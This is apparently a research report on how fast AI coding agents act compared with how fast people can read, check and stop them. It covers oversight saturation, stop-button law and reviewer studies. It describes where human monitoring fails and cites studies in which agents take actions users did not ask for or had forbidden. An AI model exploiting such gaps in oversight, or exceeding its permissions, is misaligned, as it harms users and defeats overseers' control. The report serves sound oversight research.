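# How Fast AI Agents Act Compared with What People Can Monitor

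## What would it mean for an AI agent to be too fast to supervise?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. The tools are ordinary computer functions, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking on a screen, and the model uses the result of each call to choose the next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations that already use agents to process documents, answer customers' queries and write software. Supervising an agent means seeing enough of its activity to interpret it and intervene, which is roughly what the paper means by "oversight".

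Lawyers and policy researchers now often object that AI agents act too fast for people to supervise. The objection combines two separate worries. A person may not have time to check everything the agents do, or a single action may cause harm before anyone can stop it. An employer can solve the first problem by hiring another reviewer, but another reviewer still couldn't stop an agent from deleting a file in three seconds.

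### How an agent runs

When a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails, the software around the model, called the harness, sends the request to the model. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's own coding agent, the model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the text so far, and sends all of it back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

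A step is one model call and the tool calls it produces. A request is all the steps between the programmer's instruction and the final answer. OpenAI calls a request a "turn" and says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one.

An agent's pace depends on how long the model takes to write its reply and how long the tool takes to run. The model writes in tokens, units of text of roughly three quarters of an English word. If the programmer's tests take four minutes, a faster model would not shorten that wait. The measure that matters for supervision is the action rate, which is the number of tool calls or interface actions the agent makes per minute while it is working.

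The harness also sits between the actions a model proposes and what happens on the computer, so people can use it to slow the agent down. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code lists "permission gating" among the harness's functions, along with file access and the loop itself. Reid and colleagues describe approval checkpoints, which govern how far an agent can act on its own. An agent's speed therefore depends partly on settings that someone has chosen.

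### Four ways to supervise one

In the strictest arrangement, the harness holds every proposed call until a person approves it, so the agent cannot run ahead of its supervisor. The remaining problems are that the agent can sit idle while it waits, or tire the supervisor with too many requests.

A person can also watch live and interrupt. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says users can interrupt the agent at any point, and the company's glossary describes it working "while you watch, redirect, or step away". The agent does not wait for the person, so an interruption prevents the next command but may do nothing about the one that has just finished.

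In a third arrangement, a person looks only at the actions that a fixed rule or another model flags. The fraction of actions that reaches a person is the escalation share. Reid and colleagues recommend a version of this in which automated policy handles low-risk, reversible actions and a human reviews those that are irreversible, novel or high in impact. Supervision then depends on accurate sorting, because the person never sees a dangerous action that the filter has classed as routine.

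A person can instead review the work afterwards. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a user asking for a "like" button. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back the result for the user to check. This can save a lot of attention, since the user judges one button and may skip the thirty steps behind it. Reid and colleagues, who consulted practitioners at Australian and other firms about current use, found that companies favour using agents internally for this kind of work, where a person or a program can verify the output and the outcome matters more than the process. But checking the finished button wouldn't show the user whether the agent had also sent an email along the way.

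People mix these arrangements. For example, a programmer may approve commands that access the network, glance at the rest and read the final code carefully.

### The workload test

The workload test determines whether one person has enough time for the checking they have to do. It uses the number of agents, the action rate, the escalation share, and the checking time, which is how long a person needs to understand and judge one action.

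Supervision load = agents × action rate × escalation share × checking time

The result is how many minutes of checking the agent creates per minute of work. If it is above 1, the supervisor cannot keep up.

Suppose an agent makes 2 calls a minute, and a supervisor checks every call, taking 20 seconds, or a third of a minute, for each. The load is 1 × 2 × 1 × ⅓ = 0.67, so the supervisor spends 40 seconds of every minute checking. Adding a second identical agent raises the load to 1.33, or 80 seconds of checking for every 60 seconds that pass.

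What happens at 1.33 depends on the form of supervision. If each call needs approval, the supervisor can check three calls a minute while the agents could make four, so the pair runs a quarter slower but every call is checked. If the supervisor watches live, one call in four goes unread. If the supervisor reviews the log, the backlog grows by one call a minute, and an eight-hour day leaves 480 unread calls, which would take another 160 minutes to read. The formula gives only an upper limit on how many agents a person can keep busy at once, which researchers call fan-out. Finding the actual number takes experiments.

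Calls can still wait a long time for a check when the load is below 1. Suppose four agents each make 2 calls a minute, and a quarter of the calls go to one supervisor, who takes 20 seconds on average to check each one. The load is 0.67 again, but calls arrive at irregular intervals, so some have to wait. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, which assumes random arrivals and checks of varying length, the average wait before a check begins is the average checking time multiplied by load ÷ (1 − load). That is 40 seconds at a load of 0.67 and three minutes at 0.9.

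An organisation can change each factor in the formula, and the controls that Reid and colleagues propose correspond fairly closely to those factors. Sorting by risk lowers the escalation share. Tools that search and summarise an agent's log shorten the checking time. Reid and colleagues also propose that when the queue grows past a set limit, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

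### The time test

The time test compares two durations for a single action. Time to harm runs from the start of a harmful action until its effect can no longer be prevented or undone. Time to stop runs from the same moment until a person has noticed the action, decided to stop it, and made the stop take effect. Supervision passes the test if time to stop is shorter than time to harm.

Suppose an agent starts deleting a folder, which takes 3 seconds. A supervisor who is watching needs 2 seconds to notice the command, 5 to see that it is a mistake and 1 to press the key to stop it. (The real figures would have to be measured.) Stopping the agent takes 8 seconds in total, and by then the folder has been gone for 5. No plausible amount of training would cut the supervisor's time to under 3 seconds.

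If the system moves deleted folders to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, the deletion still takes 3 seconds, but the time to harm becomes 30 days, so a supervisor who checks once a week can easily intervene in time. If the harness instead asks before any deletion, the agent is just as fast, but the deletion does not start until the supervisor agrees. The supervisor must still recognise a bad deletion when asked.

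Time to stop depends partly on whether the stop reaches everything that is running. Reid and colleagues describe agents that launch sub-agents, which may carry on after someone has shut down their parent. Time to stop also depends on someone acting, even when a machine moves at walking pace, like an escalator. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts an accident at a Massachusetts railway station in February 2026, when a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee came. He died ten days later.

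An agent can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose an agent acts only twelve times an hour and a supervisor checks each action in 20 seconds. The load is under 0.07, so the supervisor is free for most of the hour. But if one of the twelve actions is the 3-second deletion, with no bin and no approval step, the agent fails the time test because the deletion finishes before the supervisor can check it.

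The reverse case is the pair of agents from before, with a load of 1.33, working on a draft copy of a project where anyone can undo an edit for 24 hours. The reviewer cannot keep up, but at first can still check each edit in time to undo it. The backlog grows by a third of a minute every minute, so an edit made after t hours waits t/3 hours for its check. If the agents and the reviewer all worked without a break, the wait would pass 24 hours after three days, and from then on the pair would fail the time test too.

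### From Wiener to "oversight saturation"

The worry is much older than today's agents. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, author of *Cybernetics*, disputed the inference that because a machine does only what people have built into it, they can step in at any time and change what it does.

Wiener argued that machines can be too fast to supervise even if they are no cleverer than people, because over a limited range they act much faster and more precisely. People may therefore understand how a machine did its task only long after it has finished, when their criticism is too late to prevent a disaster. In his view, our understanding has to develop as fast as the machine performs. His example of a car applies the time test without calculations. By the time the driver has seen the wall and braked, the car may have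 hit it.

Later in the essay he argues that human action works by feedback, so the power to stop a machine is of little use without information about when to use it. He compares the situation to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but send back no signals about their position, so the patient cannot stand. With a machine that handles its data faster than we can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". On his account, most of the time needed to stop a machine goes to noticing and understanding the problem, and hardly any to using the switch. The harm can also be slow. In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory that is programmed for maximum output learns that he should have halted production six months earlier.

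Wiener assumed that machines are fast at narrow tasks, but he measured nothing. His best evidence was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, which supports his claim about understanding better than his claim about reaction time. He pictured one machine with one master. He assumed little about attention. The driver in his example is presumably watching the road and sees the wall too late, and the essay doesn't consider a supervisor whose attention has faded after approving many actions.

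Recent literature focuses on that tired reviewer. In a report for Australia's industry department dated 10 August 2026, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute describe "oversight saturation", a failure in which the volume of agent activity overwhelms reviewers' attention. They assume that agents act faster than their overseers can follow, that activity compounds as agents are added, and that attention declines under load. Reviewers come to trust automated output too much (automation bias) or approve requests by reflex because they never stop coming (consent fatigue), and over time may lose the skill to judge the work.

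This complicates the workload test, because checking time varies. Suppose the supervisor of the two agents gets tired and spends 5 seconds on each call instead of 20. The load drops from 1.33 to 0.33 and the queue clears, but a load below 1 indicates adequate supervision only if the checks are long enough to find mistakes. Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can set in well before any visible failure. They recommend inserting known errors into the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers catch.

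The report also says that a failure can cascade through a system of agents faster than a human can intervene. It cites research on how scrutiny declines but does not measure how fast agents act. It treats high throughput as a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes failure more likely but is not itself a failure. The assumption about scale should be tempered, because the report's own consultations found that, as of mid-2026, few organisations deliberately connected agents to one another, with coding tools the main exception.

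*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) extends this complaint to the legal system. It argues that courts decide who is responsible for an agent's conduct slowly and after the event, so the law needs a way to apply its rules to each act as it happens and as fast as agents act. The paper assumes that large numbers of agents work across organisations with no human review of each action. It proposes a registry and a set of machine-readable legal instruments, so that people exercise judgement before an agent acts. The comparison with courts is weaker than it seems, because courts are also slow compared with human employees, and employers still supervise those employees. The paper's argument about scale is stronger.

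### The stop button in law

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply a high-risk AI system in a way that lets the people overseeing it intervene in its operation or interrupt it (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated July 2026). They must be able to do this "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state". This requirement and the others in the same list of oversight abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

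The duty covers agents only when they count as high-risk systems, for example in employment, education or law enforcement. Under this year's amendments, it will apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

The paragraph sets no time limit. Unless "safe state" is read to imply one, a stop button that works in 8 seconds satisfies the wording whether the harm takes 3 seconds or 30 days. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, complains that rules of this kind rarely settle what a safe state is, who may order the stop and when, or who is responsible if nobody acts in time. He also had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. The systems in those incidents were not necessarily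 too fast to stop. Where a stop had been possible, Perez found that agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for someone to interrupt them.

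## How fast can a person read, check and react?

The workload test depends on how long checking takes, and the time test depends on how long people take to notice, understand, decide and stop. Researchers have measured these times for decades in readers, programmers, radar operators and drivers. They have fewer measurements of people judging what an AI agent proposes to do, and most date from 2026.

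### Reading

Approval prompts, logs and code changes are text, so a supervisor's reading speed sets a rough minimum time for most checks. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies covering 18,573 participants. Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, and most read at between 175 and 300. Older adults and people reading English as a second language are slower.

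Many textbooks give 300 words a minute instead. Brysbaert, a psychologist at Ghent University, traces that figure partly to unusual samples. One much-repeated table lists ten readers who closely match ten MIT undergraduates from a 1975 experiment, while larger groups in the same period read at 190 to 265 words a minute. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* reports a later experiment in which the average was 252.

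An average adult reads 238 words a minute, which is about 5 tokens a second at three quarters of a word per token. If a model writes faster than that, the reader cannot keep up without skipping text. A supervisor needs 15 seconds to read a 60-word request for approval, not counting time to think about it.

People can read faster if they accept understanding less. The reading researcher Ronald Carver put ordinary reading at 300 words a minute, skimming for ideas at 450 and scanning for a particular word at 650. His figure for ordinary reading is well above Brysbaert's average, so the two faster ones may be high as well. In a 1982 experiment that Brysbaert describes, Carver showed people 100-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 words a minute, then gave them cues and asked whether each was related to the text. Understanding fell as the speed rose, and the amount people took in per minute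 peaked at 300 words a minute. A supervisor could scan a log at 650 words a minute to see whether it mentions a certain folder, but would probably not learn whether the agent had a good reason to delete it.

### Checking code

Finding mistakes in code is much slower than reading prose. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) whose programmers logged their own time and defects. Review speed affected how many defects reviewers caught, even after adjusting for the programmers' ability. Reviewers who covered 200 lines an hour or fewer caught more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs.

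At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer spends 18 seconds on each line. If a line holds about ten words, someone reading at 238 words a minute would get through 1,400 lines in an hour, seven times as many. Even the slow reviewers could miss nearly half the defects in their own code. A person reviewing an agent's code also has to work out what the code is for, which probably takes longer.

Another widely quoted set of figures comes from SmartBear, which sells code-review software. Its advice, published on the trade site CM Crossroads, is to review 200 lines at a time, never more than 400, and to stay under 500 lines an hour. Conley quotes what appears to be the same study on his blog. Reviewers who went slower than 400 lines an hour found more defects than average, and above 450 lines an hour the number of defects found per line was below average in 87% of cases.

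The vendor and the academic researchers agree that faster reviewers find fewer defects, but the vendor's limit is about twice as high. The vendor's measure, defects found per line, is also weaker because it is low both when a reviewer rushes and when a reviewer moves quickly through code with few defects. The 200-line figure is the better limit for careful checking, and 450 is better treated as a speed above which a review probably isn't catching much.

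Reviewers may be paying less attention than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks open-source AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, from the start of 2024. The share of proposed changes with traceable AI use rose to 17%, while human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines. Comments also fell on changes with no detected AI use, so AI-written code can't be the whole explanation. Comments are only a proxy for attention and don't show how long reviews took.

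### Reacting to a signal

The fastest human response times come from simple reaction tests in the laboratory, in which people rest a finger on a key and press it as soon as they detect one signal, such as a light. Textbook values are 0.2 to 0.25 seconds for a light and slightly less for a sound.

If several signals are possible and each has its own key, the person also has to choose. The British psychologist William Hick measured this in 1952 with a set of lamps and matching keys. For n equally likely lamps, reaction time in seconds was roughly

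0.15 × log₂(n + 1)

so that each doubling of the number of lamps added about 0.15 seconds. With ten lamps the formula gives about half a second.

People in these tests expect the signal and know the right response to it. A supervisor is in that position only if another system has already recognised the danger and they just have to press stop, not if they have to work out whether a command is harmful.

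### Taking over from a machine

Drivers taking over from automated cars are the best-measured case of people resuming control of a machine. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the alert, or from the event on the road if the car gave no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Across 520 measurements, each the average for a group of drivers, the mean was 2.72 seconds and the range was 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

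A driver takes about ten times as long to react as a person in a simple reaction test, for several reasons. The driver may be looking elsewhere, which is why drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual alert. The driver's hands may be full, and holding a device added 1.33 seconds. In an earlier experiment by Zhang and others, moving the arms back to the wheel took longer than perceiving and processing the alert. The first takeover is also a surprise, and drivers were a second faster at their second. Drivers then have to look at the road before choosing what to do, and surrounding traffic added about half a second. In a study that removed nearly all of these sources of delay, people only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign, and they took 0.87 seconds.

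Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with 3 seconds before the automation reached its limit took over in 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04 seconds. The slowest average, 19.8 seconds, came from a study with a 60-second countdown. So the 2.72 seconds partly reflects how much time drivers chose to take, and they can take over faster when they have to.

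However, some of the studies found that drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the slowest responses determine the risk of a collision. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

These drivers had an alert in 486 of the 520 measurements, but supervisors of agents often don't get one. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a separate review, lists silent failures, in which the automation stops working without a warning, among the factors that significantly change takeover time. Estimates of how much an alert helps differ. Zhang and colleagues found that it saved 0.58 seconds, while *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates that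 it reduces takeover time by 64.7%.

Drivers' reaction times could be longer or shorter than those of someone supervising an agent. A supervisor at a keyboard doesn't have to move their arms to a steering wheel, so the physical part should be shorter. But a driver can see at a glance that a lorry has stopped ahead, while a supervisor has to read a command and remember what the agent was supposed to be doing.

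### Watching for rare events

All of these times apply only if the person notices the event. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. In his clock test, published in 1948, observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to press a key. Over two hours, observers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter or more in each later half-hour. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. It usually appears within the first half-hour, and much of it within the first 15 minutes.

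Later researchers have argued over why it happens. An older view was that watching is dull and people become less alert. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue in their 2008 review, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, that sustained watching is demanding and wears people out. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) question whether observers in many modern experiments become worse at detecting signals over time. The observers may instead become less willing to report a signal, and the data can't easily separate these two explanations because observers raise almost no false alarms.

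Either way, a supervisor would let the harmful action through, but the remedies differ. Breaks should help a tired observer. An observer who has stopped expecting errors needs to meet more real ones, which is a reason to plant known errors in the approval stream, as Reid and colleagues recommend. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to agents. An agent's log is more interesting than a blank dial but harder to judge.

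### Judging an agent's action

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed people as they approved or refused agents' requests. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each 12 requests in areas such as email and procurement. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set earlier. In one, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, and only the agent's earlier steps reveal that the file contains raw invoice data the user said not to share. Each volunteer saw one of four interfaces.

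| Interface | Median decision time | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Description and exact details of the call | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% |

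People who saw more of the evidence took more than twice as long and approved far fewer unsafe requests. Organising the same evidence better seems to have saved about 5 seconds. Unsafe approvals also fell further, but that could be chance, since each interface had only 20 volunteers. Even with the best interface, people approved a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests they saw were unsafe, and Hossain and colleagues expect professional reviewers who rarely meet a violation to behave differently. Judging by the vigilance research, they would probably do worse.

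*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports much shorter times. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action spent 142.1 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds an action, which is enough time to read about 30 words. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions. They probably approved some of the others deliberately, since 88% of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

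For another 44 participants, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to them. These participants had 44% fewer decisions to make but spent only 16% less time, a total of 120 seconds, or 12 seconds per decision. The model seems to have handled actions that people would have approved quickly anyway, though these are raw averages from different groups of people. In the workload test, then, lowering the escalation share may raise the average checking time, in which case the load would fall by less than the formula gives with a fixed checking time.

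People may check an agent's work faster without checking it more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. When the task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant, ordering a pizza, believed a log entry saying the agent had put three items in the cart, although the cart held two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

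When a check finds a mistake, the user has to diagnose it, correct it and have the agent redo the steps that followed. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.54% sooner when they confirmed the agent's progress at chosen points along the way than when they confirmed only at the end.

### Human speeds by stage

Someone waiting for a signal can see it and press a key in a fraction of a second. Understanding an agent's action and deciding what to do about it takes 8 to 39 seconds, which is most of the time a supervisor needs to stop the agent, as Wiener expected. The supervisor in the folder-deletion example, who saw the mistake in 5 seconds, was faster than the average person in Yan's study.

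Few experiments time one stage alone, so several rows cover more than one.

| Stage | What the person does | Rate or time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Notices an expected light and presses a key | 0.2–0.25 s | Textbook value |
| See | Watches for rare signals with no alert | Misses about 15% in the first half-hour, a quarter or more later | Mackworth |
| Understand | Reads prose in full | 238 words a minute (most adults 175–300) | Brysbaert |
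| Understand | Skims for ideas | About 450 words a minute | Carver's estimate |
| Understand | Reviews code carefully | 200 lines an hour or fewer | Kemerer and Paulk |
| Understand | Reviews code at the vendor's upper limit | 400–500 lines an hour | CM Crossroads, Conley |
| Understand and decide | Approves or refuses an everyday action described in plain words | About 8 s | Yan |
| Understand and decide | Approves or refuses an action that may break an earlier restriction | 16 s with a short prompt, 39 s with a full log | Hossain and colleagues |
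| Decide | Picks the right key for one of several known signals | 0.15 s more for each doubling of the options | Hick |
| Act | Brakes at a conspicuous stop sign (includes seeing it) | 0.87 s | Zhang and colleagues |
| All four | Takes over an automated car | 2.72 s on average, 2.25 s if urgent, 3.95 s if not | Zhang and colleagues |

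## How fast do coding agents act?

Someone who takes 8 to 39 seconds to judge an action can judge 1.5 to 7.5 actions a minute. Coding agents on average work within that range, making about 2.5 tool calls a minute while working, according to the most detailed public record of their everyday use. But the calls come in bursts, some too fast for anyone to check, and the agent is idle between requests.

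For *TraceLab* (2026), Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Washington, collected the logs that Claude Code and Codex save by default. The logs cover 43 developers' daily work between September 2025 and June 2026, and include 4,265 sessions, 357,161 steps and 432,510 tool calls. A session is one continuing conversation with an agent, in which a person can make any number of requests. Every event has a timestamp, so the researchers could work out how long the model took to write, how long the tools took to run and how long the agent waited for a person.

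### The pace of a request

The table gives their figures for a single request. The 90th percentile is the value that one request in ten exceeds.

| Per request | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 10.8 | 2 | 30 | 113 |
| Time the model spends writing | 1.7 min | 28.8 s | 3.7 min | 13.6 min |
| Time the tools spend running | 2.5 min | 0.3 s | 2.3 min | 34.4 min |
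| Total time | 4.3 min | 38.3 s | 6.4 min | 43.9 min |

Dividing the mean number of calls by the mean time gives 2.5 calls a minute, or one every 24 seconds. Dividing the total number of calls by the total working time of 2,783 hours gives a similar rate of 2.6 a minute.

The median request takes 38 seconds and has two tool calls. A minority of large requests raise the mean time to nearly seven times the median, and one request in a hundred takes 44 minutes or more.

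With a tail this long, adding or multiplying medians gives wrong answers. The median step takes about 5 seconds, 4.9 for the model to write and 0.1 for the tools to run. (This is a sum of two medians, so the true figure is probably a little different.) At that rate, an average request, which has nearly nine steps, would last about 44 seconds. It actually lasts 4.3 minutes, because a few steps take many minutes but barely affect the median. The median writing time and median tool time in the table add up to 29.1 seconds, but the median total is 38.3, because the request with the median writing time isn't the one with the median tool time. Means do add up, so the workload test needs the mean rate.

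Calls that last more than a minute make up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of the time spent in tools. In Claude Code, 70% of calls finish within a second, and together they account for less than 1% of its tool time. Some of the slow calls include human response time, because one of Claude Code's tools asks the user a question and waits for the reply.

A supervisor usually has nothing new to check while a long test runs, so they can use the time to catch up. Excluding calls longer than a minute and the time they take, the agents make about 5 calls a minute, or one every 12 seconds.

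A person who checked every call as quickly as Yan's participants, in about 8 seconds, would have a supervision load of 0.33 at the average pace and 0.67 in the busier stretches. At the 16 seconds Hossain's volunteers took with a short description, the loads are 0.68 and 1.4. At the 39 seconds they took with a full log, the load is 1.6 even at the average pace, so one agent is too much for one person. These loads are only a guide, because none of these people were judging shell commands.

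Not every call needs a check. Of the Codex calls that Zhu and colleagues could time exactly, about a quarter used a tool that mostly waits for an earlier command to finish, and many of Claude Code's calls only read a file. Other calls matter a great deal. *RECEIPT* (2026) examines the logs of six developers who build a commercial document-review product. In those logs, 42% of the shell commands run by the main agents involved web infrastructure, and some of the programs can restart services, install packages or alter databases. A supervisor who knows only that an agent makes one call every 24 seconds can't tell which calls need checking.

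### Writing speed against reading speed

In TraceLab, Claude writes at a median of 46.8 tokens a second, or about 2,100 words a minute, nearly nine times as fast as an average adult reads. Codex writes at 33.9 tokens a second, or about 1,500 words a minute. Both figures include the pause before the model's first token. Measured from the start of its visible text, Codex's median is 61.3 tokens a second.

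The model writes a median of 214 tokens per step, or about 160 words, in about 5 seconds. An average reader would need 40 seconds to read that text. Before writing, the model also takes in a median of 875 new tokens, mostly the results of earlier tool calls. A person would need nearly three and a half minutes per step to read both the new input and the output.

That comparison relies on medians and counts some text twice, because Claude and one of the Codex models receive their own previous output again as new input. Totals avoid both problems. The agents wrote 186.9 million tokens, which would take about 9,800 hours to read at 238 words a minute, or 3.5 times as long as the agents took to do the work. Zhu and colleagues also counted 398 million tokens of text in tool results that the models had not already seen. Reading that as well would take about 30,700 hours in total, 11 times as long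 as the work.

No supervisor could read everything, because part of the output is hidden. Reasoning models write out intermediate working before they answer or call a tool, and the logs store this text only in encrypted form. This reasoning made up 41% of Codex's output, but Claude's logs don't count it separately. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning took up between 29% and 68% of the output when Claude Code ran standard tests with two freely available models, Qwen and Gemma, and reasoning switched on. If Claude hid the same share as Codex, someone would need about 5,800 hours to read all the visible output, still twice as long as the work took. The estimate is rough because it assumes three quarters of a word per token, which is a figure for prose, and much of this text is code, which people read more slowly.

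People don't need to read everything a coding agent writes. Much of it is tool calls, which made up 51% to 64% of the output from Qwen's reasoning mode in four of the five sets of tests that Yuan and colleagues used. If an agent edits the same file six times, the developer can read the finished file once, and if a test prints 400 lines, the developer may need only the last one.

A reviewer who skips parts of a session can miss the reason for a short command, which may lie far back. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial agent's session in which, at the 261st step, the model processed 166,721 tokens and then wrote 151. Someone new to the session would need almost nine hours to read that input. The developer who started the session already knows much of it, so a newcomer can't take over the review at the developer's speed.

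### How much faster models can write

A model's writing speed depends partly on how many customers share the hardware. Chang and colleagues ran the model behind a computer-use agent on their own server and changed only the number of requests the server handled at once. With one request at a time, each token took 7 milliseconds, or about 143 tokens a second. With four at a time, each token took 30 milliseconds, or about 33 tokens a second. A provider can therefore offer faster writing at a higher price by giving each customer a larger share of a machine.

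A model that generates 143 tokens a second produces about 6,400 words a minute, 27 times as fast as a person reads. At that speed, it would finish the median step of 214 tokens in 1.5 seconds.

Crowding slows agents down. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents on one server from 15 to 25, each agent's writing speed fell from 30 tokens a second to 10, because the machine ran out of memory for the agents' histories. Speed also depends on the model. In tests by Chang and colleagues, one version of DeepSeek's V4 model wrote 51 tokens a second and a larger version wrote 21. Even 10 tokens a second is twice as fast as the average person reads, so the average reader would fall behind at every speed in these studies.

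Faster text generation matters more to someone who checks each call. If the models in TraceLab generated text three times as fast, they would make about 3.5 calls a minute instead of 2.5. The rate would not triple because the tools would take as long to run as before.

Models also save time by writing less. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Code and Codex used several models to edit code for robotics tasks. The median session with GPT-6 Sol, one of the newest models, took about 3 minutes, and the model wrote 3,200 tokens of reasoning per round of feedback. DeepSeek V4 took 29 minutes and wrote 69,200 tokens per round. GPT-6 Sol also improved the robots' success rate by 20 points, compared with 6 for DeepSeek V4.

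The median sessions in that study had at least 22 actions, so GPT-6 Sol probably acted seven or more times a minute, nearly three times the average pace in TraceLab. A supervisor would have about 8 seconds to check each action, roughly what Yan's participants took. DeepSeek V4 took at most 47 steps in 29 minutes, or fewer than two a minute. These rates are approximate because they divide one median by another, but the difference is large enough that whether one person can keep up can depend on the choice of model.

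### Agents spend most of their time waiting

Coding agents spend most of their session time waiting for a person. In TraceLab, gaps before the user's next message make up 92.3% of all session time, while the model's writing takes 3.3% and the tools 4.8%.

A few sessions that stayed open for days dominate that figure. Sessions last 8.2 hours on average, but the median session lasts 5.1 minutes and consists of one request, so it has no gap. Zhu and colleagues therefore also calculated the shares with each gap capped at one hour. With that cap, people account for 64.3% of session time, the model for 14.5% and the tools for 21.2%.

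Other services show a similar pattern. Chang and colleagues examined a day of logs from an unnamed commercial coding agent, covering 35,037 sessions. The median session executed for only 20% of its lifetime, and 70% of sessions executed for less than half. Most pauses lasted between 1 and 10 minutes, and some lasted overnight.

The two percentages measure different things. The 92% is a share of total hours across all sessions, so one session left open for a week outweighs hundreds of short ones. The 20% is for the median session and comes from a one-day record, which can't include a week-long pause. The pauses also differ, because the commercial agent was sometimes waiting for a sub-agent rather than a person.

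Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, found the same imbalance in a Microsoft research assistant that searches a company's documents. The median time between model calls was 7.5 seconds within a request and 125 seconds between requests. Gaps between requests were only 7% of all gaps but made up 92.6% of the idle time.

### Are the gaps time for review?

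A developer could carefully check every tool call during the gaps, but would need almost all of that time to do it. An average session in TraceLab has 101 tool calls. Checking them all at the slowest speed in Hossain's experiment would take 65 minutes, and the gaps add up to about 72 minutes if each is counted as an hour at most.

The logs don't show what people did in the gaps before their next message. Zhu and colleagues label these gaps "human thinking", but they may include reading the answer, running the program, typing the next request, eating lunch or working on another session. About five sixths of the total gap time falls more than an hour into a gap, when the person was probably doing something else.

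The median gap is also short, at 1.4 minutes. In that time, a person can read about 330 words of prose or, at 200 lines an hour, properly review fewer than five lines of code. That may be enough for the median request, which has only two tool calls, but not for one with 30.

On the other hand, the gaps don't include all the time developers spend checking. If a developer reads the finished code for an hour and then closes the session, the log shows no gap because no message follows. Developers can also read while the agent is still working.

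Interviews suggest that full review is rare. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking and quick judgement rather than full review, and another in which four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details in their assistant's output.

For 253,391 Codex calls, the log records both how long the command ran and how long the whole call took, including any wait for approval. The two times differed by 0.24 seconds or less for 90% of the calls. A person needs about that long to press a key when an expected light comes on, so nobody can have read and approved those commands one at a time. The longest 1% of delays were 10 seconds or more, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that some of them were waits for approval.

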